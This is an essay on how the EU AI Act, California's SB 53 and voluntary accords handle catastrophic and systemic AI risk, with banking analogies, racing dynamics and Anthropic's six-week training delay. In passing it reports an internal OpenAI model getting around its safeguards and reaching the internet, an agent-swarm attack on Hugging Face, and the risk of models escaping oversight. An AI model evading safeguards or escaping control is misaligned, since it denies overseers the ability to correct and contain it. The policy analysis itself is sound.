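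### The European Code

The EU's AI Act, a binding law accompanied by a voluntary code, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In finance, the term means the risk that a whole system fails because its parts are connected. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under this requirement if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

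The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for others that their models might pose.

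One commitment requires the developer to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. The developer must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also forbids retaliation against employees who share concerns about systemic risk with the authorities, so the engineer who got past the filters would have some protection if the company complied.

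Another commitment covers acceptance criteria, which a developer uses to decide whether a risk is low enough. For each systemic risk, the developer normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it.

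The developer chooses the tiers but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. It must submit its safety framework and, for each model it puts on the market, a report explaining why it finds the risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must usually test the model too, but the developer can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

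OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect, so there has been little time to see how well the Code works.

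### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The developer must describe in the framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it governs the whole process. The framework must also cover the risks of models the developer uses only internally, including the danger that a model might get round human oversight. The law requires the developer to review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version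 and its reasons within 30 days.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

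These details exclude some serious harms. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find flaws in hospital software, then plans and directs the attack itself. If 200 patients die, the harm is well above the threshold, but the model acted under human oversight, and the provision on expert-level help covers only weapons. The top risk on the hypothetical developer's register may therefore fall outside the law. So would a model that caused 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents.

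Legislators had good reasons to keep the definition narrow. A short list of extreme events is easier for companies to plan for and for courts to apply, and it spares developers from writing catastrophe plans for minor harms such as offensive jokes. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a fixed rule, and it will become outdated as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

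The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the penalty. Other companies and members of the public cannot sue under the statute, though they may have claims under other laws. Duball describes a class action that relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

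### Whose harm, and whose limit?

| | White House accord | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | People threatened by cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or models that break into systems | The public, including its health, safety and fundamental rights | People killed or injured, or owners of property damaged, in one large incident of a listed kind |
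| Who sets the acceptable level | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The company |
| Who checks | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | The attorney general; the law requires no audit |
| What the company publishes | Nothing under the four layers | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk | Its framework, with some redactions, and a report on each new model |
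| What a breach costs | No penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

All three instruments improve on plain ERM by applying a corporate risk management structure to harm to the public. A developer that follows SB 53, for example, has to consider a biological attack even if no victim could trace the attack to its model.

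These rules do much less to supply an outside standard. The hypothetical board that accepts a 1% chance each year of criminals using its model to kill 1,000 people is accepting far more risk than other industries allow. Under the accord, the company still passes if its controls keep the risk at the level it intended. If the attack is of a kind listed in SB 53, the company must publish how it judges and reduces the risk. It breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework or misleads people about the danger, but it may accept the 1% risk and need not state that number.

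SB 53 may expose candid companies to more risk than vague ones, because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily. A developer that promises to keep a model offline until testers succeed in fewer than 2% of attempts can be fined if it releases the model at 3%, but it will be hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider the results of appropriate testing."

The European system comes closest to an outside standard because a regulator can reject the company's judgment of how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office could ask why the board thinks 1% is acceptable, and the Commission could order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit, so the company can learn the limit only by arguing with the regulator. The result will depend on whether the AI Office has enough technical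 staff to challenge a developer that knows its model far better. That gap in knowledge was the reason for choosing management-based regulation.

### Value choices that look technical

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the trouble begins earlier, when lawmakers decide to treat the harms of AI as risks. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she distinguishes four models of risk regulation that lawmakers could borrow:

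- In the quantitative model, a public agency estimates risks in numbers and weighs costs against benefits.
- In the model of democratic oversight, an organisation has to assess the effects of a project and let the public see and discuss the assessment. American environmental law uses this for large public works.
- In the model of resource allocation, a regulator uses risk to decide which companies deserve most of its inspectors' time.
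- In enterprise risk management, the company assesses and reduces its own risks.

The models differ in who makes the decisions and who can object to them. In a quantitative system, a public agency has to defend its figures. Under democratic oversight, people who live near a planned motorway can read the assessment before construction begins. ERM gives outsiders the least chance to object, because managers make the decisions in meetings that only they attend.

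Kaminski argues that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. The bank's lending agent is an example. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 from the first group and 60 from the second would repay. An agent that never made a mistake would approve exactly those people. To approve 70 from each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not.

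Lending law limits what the bank may do here, but testing cannot determine which result is fairer. A risk register might reduce the question to the entry "bias: medium", with a metric chosen by whoever set up the test. People who would have cared a great deal about the choice may never learn that anyone made it.

She also objects that risk regulation works best for harms that people can count, and that it tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes they should not use it at all. It usually does nothing to compensate the injured. A court that hears an injured person's claim learns what went wrong in a particular case, and other companies get a warning from the judgment that they would not get from a company's own risk assessment.

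Defenders of management-based regulation can answer that companies make these choices anyway. Without SB 53, a developer would still decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, but it would not have to write anything down. Publication lets critics examine those choices. Not For Private Gain could not have complained that OpenAI's framework for SB 53 was weaker than its older one unless both documents were public.

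Lawmakers do not have to use risk management for everything. The EU prohibits some uses of AI outright, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so a company there cannot decide that the risk is tolerable. Lawmakers can also keep liability alongside planning rules. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers are all essential.

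The defenders are right that a published framework is better than a secret one, and that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed technical rules for every model. But these points support letting companies choose how to manage risk more than they support letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer knows more than a legislator about how to test a filter, but it has no special knowledge of how many strangers' lives a useful product is worth, and it has a financial interest in the answer. A government could therefore leave the methods to companies and set the limit itself, as aviation regulators did, even if the first limit had to be rough.

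### Who may call themselves independent

If a government leaves the methods to companies, outsiders have to rely heavily on whoever checks the work. The accord requires an "independent" external auditor without defining independence. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. She points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that the report left out the largest risks, and customers might then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

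Desai wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications for assessors, require them to disclose conflicts of interest and have someone independent review their work. Assessors should make clear in their reports what they left out. Like Schuett, she thinks assessors need expertise in both auditing and AI.

Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, as she discloses, so she would profit from rules that required accredited assessors. Patrick Sullivan asks for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He works for A-LIGN, which sells cybersecurity compliance audits, according to his staff profile, A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan*. The summary of his article openly includes a commercial argument, that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Self-interest is a reason to be wary of the remedies established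 firms propose, since they may want entry requirements stricter than the public needs, but they could still be right about the gap.

Experience in accounting supports them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost far more than the audit fee by disputing Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect them.

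An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe changing this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

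Under the accord, AI developers can choose, pay and replace their auditors, roughly as the Gujarat factories could at first. An alternative has existed since at least 2021, when the researcher Deborah Raji proposed a national board that would certify AI auditors, set standards for audits and oversee them. Under her plan, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, regulators would also ensure that certified auditors could get the data they needed, and reports from a national incident system would help determine what to audit first.

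Such a board might struggle to find auditors. NTIA's *Ecosystem requirements*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, cites one large AI company's observation that most people with the right skills work in private laboratories. It also warns that nondisclosure agreements may stop outside testers from making their findings public. A board could address this by refusing to certify any audit whose main findings were suppressed, but training enough auditors would take years.

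The Gujarat auditors could also check factories against legal limits on pollution set by the state. Under the accord, even an honest auditor can report only whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended. Reforming the audit market would not give AI auditors legal limits to check against.

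## Harms that many companies produce together

A company can stay within a strict legal limit, pass an honest audit and still contribute to a disaster, because some risks depend on what other companies do at the same time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks had risk departments, limits and regulators who examined them one by one. But many had used borrowed money to buy similar mortgage securities, and when prices fell, they all tried to protect themselves in the same way.

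Suppose a bank holds assets worth 100. It bought them with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of equity, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses. As a precaution, the bank keeps its assets at ten times its equity. If prices fall 5%, the assets are worth 95. The bank still owes 90, so its equity has halved to 5. Under its own rule, it can now hold only 50 in assets, so it sells 45 and uses the money to repay debt.

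| | Assets | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Prices fall 5% | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| The bank sells 45 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Other banks' sales push prices down another 5% | 47.5 | 45 | 2.5 |
| The bank sells 22.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The first sale is sensible, because if the bank had kept all 95, a further fall of just over 5% would have bankrupted it. But other banks follow similar rules and sell similar assets, so prices fall again and everyone has to sell more. Even a bank that never bought a bad mortgage loses money if it owns assets the others are selling.

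A regulator who examined this bank alone would probably have approved of the sale. After the crisis, governments therefore added macroprudential oversight, which watches the financial system as a whole. The Dodd–Frank Act, which made large banks set up risk committees, also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for threats to the whole system. International rules introduced extra equity that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones. If the bank above had started with equity of 15, the same 5% fall would have left it with 10 against assets of 95, and it would not have had to sell anything.

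Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed a similar change of view for AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They used the term structural risk for harm that comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts, where a change in one party's behaviour would leave the danger about as large as before. They observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and so look for a malicious user or a careless engineer. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

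This fits poorly with ERM, which assigns each risk to an owner who can do something about it. The bank's head of trading could own the risk of losing money in a falling market, but not the risk that all banks sell at once.

### One model behind many companies

AI most resembles the banking example when many deployers rely on the same model. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one in ten creditworthy applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will refuse only one such applicant in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all use one developer's model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, all three will refuse one in ten. Each bank's risk register shows a 10% error rate in both cases, so only someone who compares the banks' decisions can discover how many creditworthy applicants are refused by all three.

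As with the banks' sales, a backup plan that works for one customer can fail when many use it at once. Suppose three developers each serve customers who need 100 units of computing power, and each has 120 units available. One developer's service goes down, and its customers follow their backup plans and switch to the other two, half to each. Each remaining developer now faces demand for 150 units and can supply only 120. Its service slows or stops, even for customers who had never used the first developer.

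Ordinary software has already failed on this scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to suspend services the same day. An AI model's failure could also be less obvious than a crash. The model might give the same bad advice in a thousand companies for months before anyone noticed.

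Deployers have some reason of their own to avoid relying on the same model as their competitors. A bank that uses a different model, or keeps enough staff to lend without one, can stay open when the others close. But the spare staff cost money and are rarely needed, and the bank isn't rewarded for making the whole system sturdier.

### Falling behind as a risk

If a developer wants to delay a model for safety, its own risk managers may object. ERM covers everything that could upset the company's objectives, and losing the market to a competitor is one of the largest such threats. COSO's 2017 revision tied risk more closely to strategy, which makes it natural to list that threat in the risk register.

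Suppose two developers can each launch a model now or spend six more weeks on safety. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars. If both launch now, they earn less than if both wait, because accidents and lawsuits put customers off.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A launches now** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

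If B waits, A earns 14 by launching and 10 by waiting. If B launches, A earns 8 by launching and 4 by waiting. Each company's risk manager would therefore recommend launching, regardless of what the other company does. Each company then earns 8, when it would have earned 10 if both had waited, and the table does not include harm to the public.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table: a higher reward when both wait (the 10), a smaller loss for a company that waits alone (the 4), a smaller gain for one that launches alone (the 14), and a worse result when both launch (the 8). The fifth is trust that the other company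 will wait.

With the original numbers, A should launch even if it is certain that B will wait, so trust doesn't help. Suppose a regulator or angry customers cut the gain from launching alone from 14 to 9. A now prefers to wait if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. If a company that waits alone also earns 7 instead of 4, that threshold falls to 50%. Small changes in the rewards can therefore give each company a reason to keep a promise to wait, provided it trusts the other to do the same.

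The argument depends on companies gaining an advantage by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader and see how regulators respond. They also think it unrealistic to assume that companies care only about profit, and warn that assuming so may help make it true.

Competition has affected safety decisions in practice, however. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A risk register could have listed both a collision and the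 loss of the unit's funding, but the engineers reduced the risk to their funding by increasing the risk of a collision.

AI developers' staff describe similar pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

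Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. However, a company has most influence when it leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore has to race towards more powerful AI to lead on safety, and that it draws its competitors into the races on both capability and safety.

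### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent decision to slow down gives some evidence of what one company can achieve. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). The announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

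Amodei (2026) had explained his wider reasons in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models.

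Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

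The estimate comes from a model of events that have never happened, and it measures only part of what Anthropic wants from the delay. If six weeks of security work stopped a foreign government from stealing Anthropic's AI model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later, but it would not have made a competitor's model any safer.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that improves later ones. Amodei wants legislators to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

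| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the rapid stage of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day rule would not provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

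The delay counts against the bleakest view of racing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence of what investors think about safety, but they did not punish the company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

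Outsiders cannot easily judge how much either company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone with access to the company's plans could answer that.

### Harm without an event

Unlike a banking crisis, gradual changes such as job displacement may never produce a moment when companies know that something has gone wrong. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, a single decisive event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually call these smaller harms ethical or social risks and treat them separately from catastrophe.

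A small change at each company can matter a great deal when it pushes the total past a threshold. Suppose new jobs and retraining can absorb 100,000 displaced workers a year. If 1,000 companies each replace 90 people with AI every year, everyone eventually finds work. If they each replace 120, the total exceeds that limit by 20,000 a year, and after five years 100,000 people are out of work. No company would notice much difference between replacing 90 people and replacing 120, and each company's ERM programme would probably record the savings as progress towards an objective.

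Companies can also degrade the supply of information together. A news site saves money by publishing unchecked AI-written articles, and if only a few sites do it, readers can go elsewhere. If most do, readers may stop trusting news in general, and the sites that still pay people to check facts lose readers too. Those sites could list this as a risk, but they could treat it only by advertising their standards or giving them up.

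Many scholars agree that AI's large-scale harms build up in this way. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the dangers described in 86 papers, chosen from 1,781 documents, into 13 categories. It uses "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act's sense, not the financial one, and concludes that such harms rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden.

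Their categories include economic disruption, environmental damage, concentration of power and irreversible changes to social life. None of these is among the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must consider, although a developer may have to add them if it finds that its model poses them.

There are good reasons not to treat such a list as a forecast. Uuk and colleagues recorded what the papers described without judging whether it was plausible. Societies also adapt to gradual change, as they did when machines replaced most farm workers. Nobody has identified a point at which AI's smaller harms would combine into a catastrophe, and if one exists, no company will find it by looking only at its own records.

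### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank regulators can add up losses across banks and see when ten of them own the same security, because banks measure nearly everything in money and report it in similar accounts. AI has no equivalent of the balance sheet, so a regulator would have to combine harms as different as wrongful refusals, stolen data and deaths, and would usually not know which companies depend on which model.

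The parties also have different reasons to accept oversight. The crisis that banks caused hurt them too, so their owners stood to gain from a safer system. Shared failures hurt deployers similarly. Developers, however, may profit greatly from job displacement, and a company that wins a race has little reason to regret the race.

Macroprudential oversight of AI would have to rely much more on prevention than oversight of banks does. In a banking panic, the central bank can stop the forced sales by lending money, but no authority can retrieve a model's weights once criminals have copied them, or undo an epidemic.

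One careless developer might cause a catastrophe alone. Bank regulators needed a new kind of oversight because ordinary supervision of individual banks missed the connections between them. AI needs both kinds at once, because nobody yet sets strict limits for individual developers, and ten developers who each accept a 1% yearly risk can together produce a far larger one.

### Measures beyond the company

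| Measure | What it supplies | What each company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A cost to the company for harming outsiders | Keep tests and logs that show what it knew and did |
| Compulsory insurance | Money for victims, and an insurer who sees many companies' risks | Report accurately which models it uses and how well its safeguards work |
| Shared incident reporting | Warnings from other companies' failures | Detect its own incidents and act on other companies' warnings |
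| System-wide stress tests | A view of the connections between companies | List every use of AI and keep a backup plan that staff have tried |
| Limits set by regulators | A ceiling that also binds competitors | Estimate its risk honestly and stop at the limit |
| Agreements among developers | Assurance that others will slow down too | Control its own projects well enough to keep its promises |

Liability is weakest when many companies contribute to a harm, because victims must usually show who caused their injury. Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard a case brought by women who blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

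Victims of AI-written fraud might try the same argument, but every company's DES was chemically the same, while one developer's safeguards may be much better than another's. A worker who loses a job to lawful competition has no claim. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's argument that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety, and agrees with both points.

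An insurer has a strong reason to look for failures that could hit many customers at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it expects about ten claims a year, totaling about $100 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. An insurer that wants to survive will therefore ask each customer which model it uses, and could learn which companies depend on the same model, information that no bank or hospital has.

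Insurance can also give companies a stake in each other's conduct. Under the Price–Anderson Act, the operators of American nuclear reactors must buy insurance and contribute to a common fund if an accident at any operator's plant exceeds that cover. A similar fund for AI would increase what Askell and colleagues call the shared downside, because a developer would help pay for a competitor's disaster. But the Act limits the industry's total payments, so the largest harms would still fall on the public.

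Shared reporting helps most with events that each company sees only once or twice. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which looks for patterns across airlines. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. In September, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, since similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers could have compared these incidents earlier if they had known about each other's.

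A stress test can find problems before any incident. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against the same hypothetical recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital. A similar test for AI might require all large banks to work for a day without one developer's model. In the example with three developers, the test would show that the other two could not take on the extra customers, which no bank could discover by testing its plan on its own.

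The result of a stress test depends on choosing the right scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low short-term interest rates. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was not part of the 2022 test, failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds.

Regulatory limits address racing more directly, because a company loses less by waiting if its competitors must wait too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, as well as its training or use inside the company. Lifland supports this, although he expects disputes about individual decisions because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which a regulator could measure more easily than it could judge an argument that a model is safe.

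They also disagree about how much a national limit can achieve. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States does not lead China by nearly that long, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he seems to expect that slowing down at home could bring much of the benefit. American limits might achieve a good deal if a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, but if it would take ten years, they would mostly determine which country takes the risk.

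Developers could instead agree on limits among themselves. On the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, getting every frontier developer to agree probably won't be easy.

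Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what such agreements need: a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a way to monitor compliance, and a credible punishment for crossing the line. OpenAI's proposal addresses the first two. For monitoring, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each developer with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could tell a developer's competitors whether a six-week delay was real, which would give two companies the trust they need before both will wait.

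Punishing companies that break an agreement is harder without a government. Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to launch later can look like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The public should also want a government involved because the leading developers might otherwise choose rules that new competitors could not afford to follow.

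None of these measures does much about job displacement, which breaks no law and may involve no incident. Governments would have to rely on older tools such as unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes, and they would need to know early which jobs were disappearing. Companies could help by reporting how many jobs they expect to replace with AI. Many will already have the figure in their business plans, but only a government can add up the figures and compare the total with the number of new jobs.
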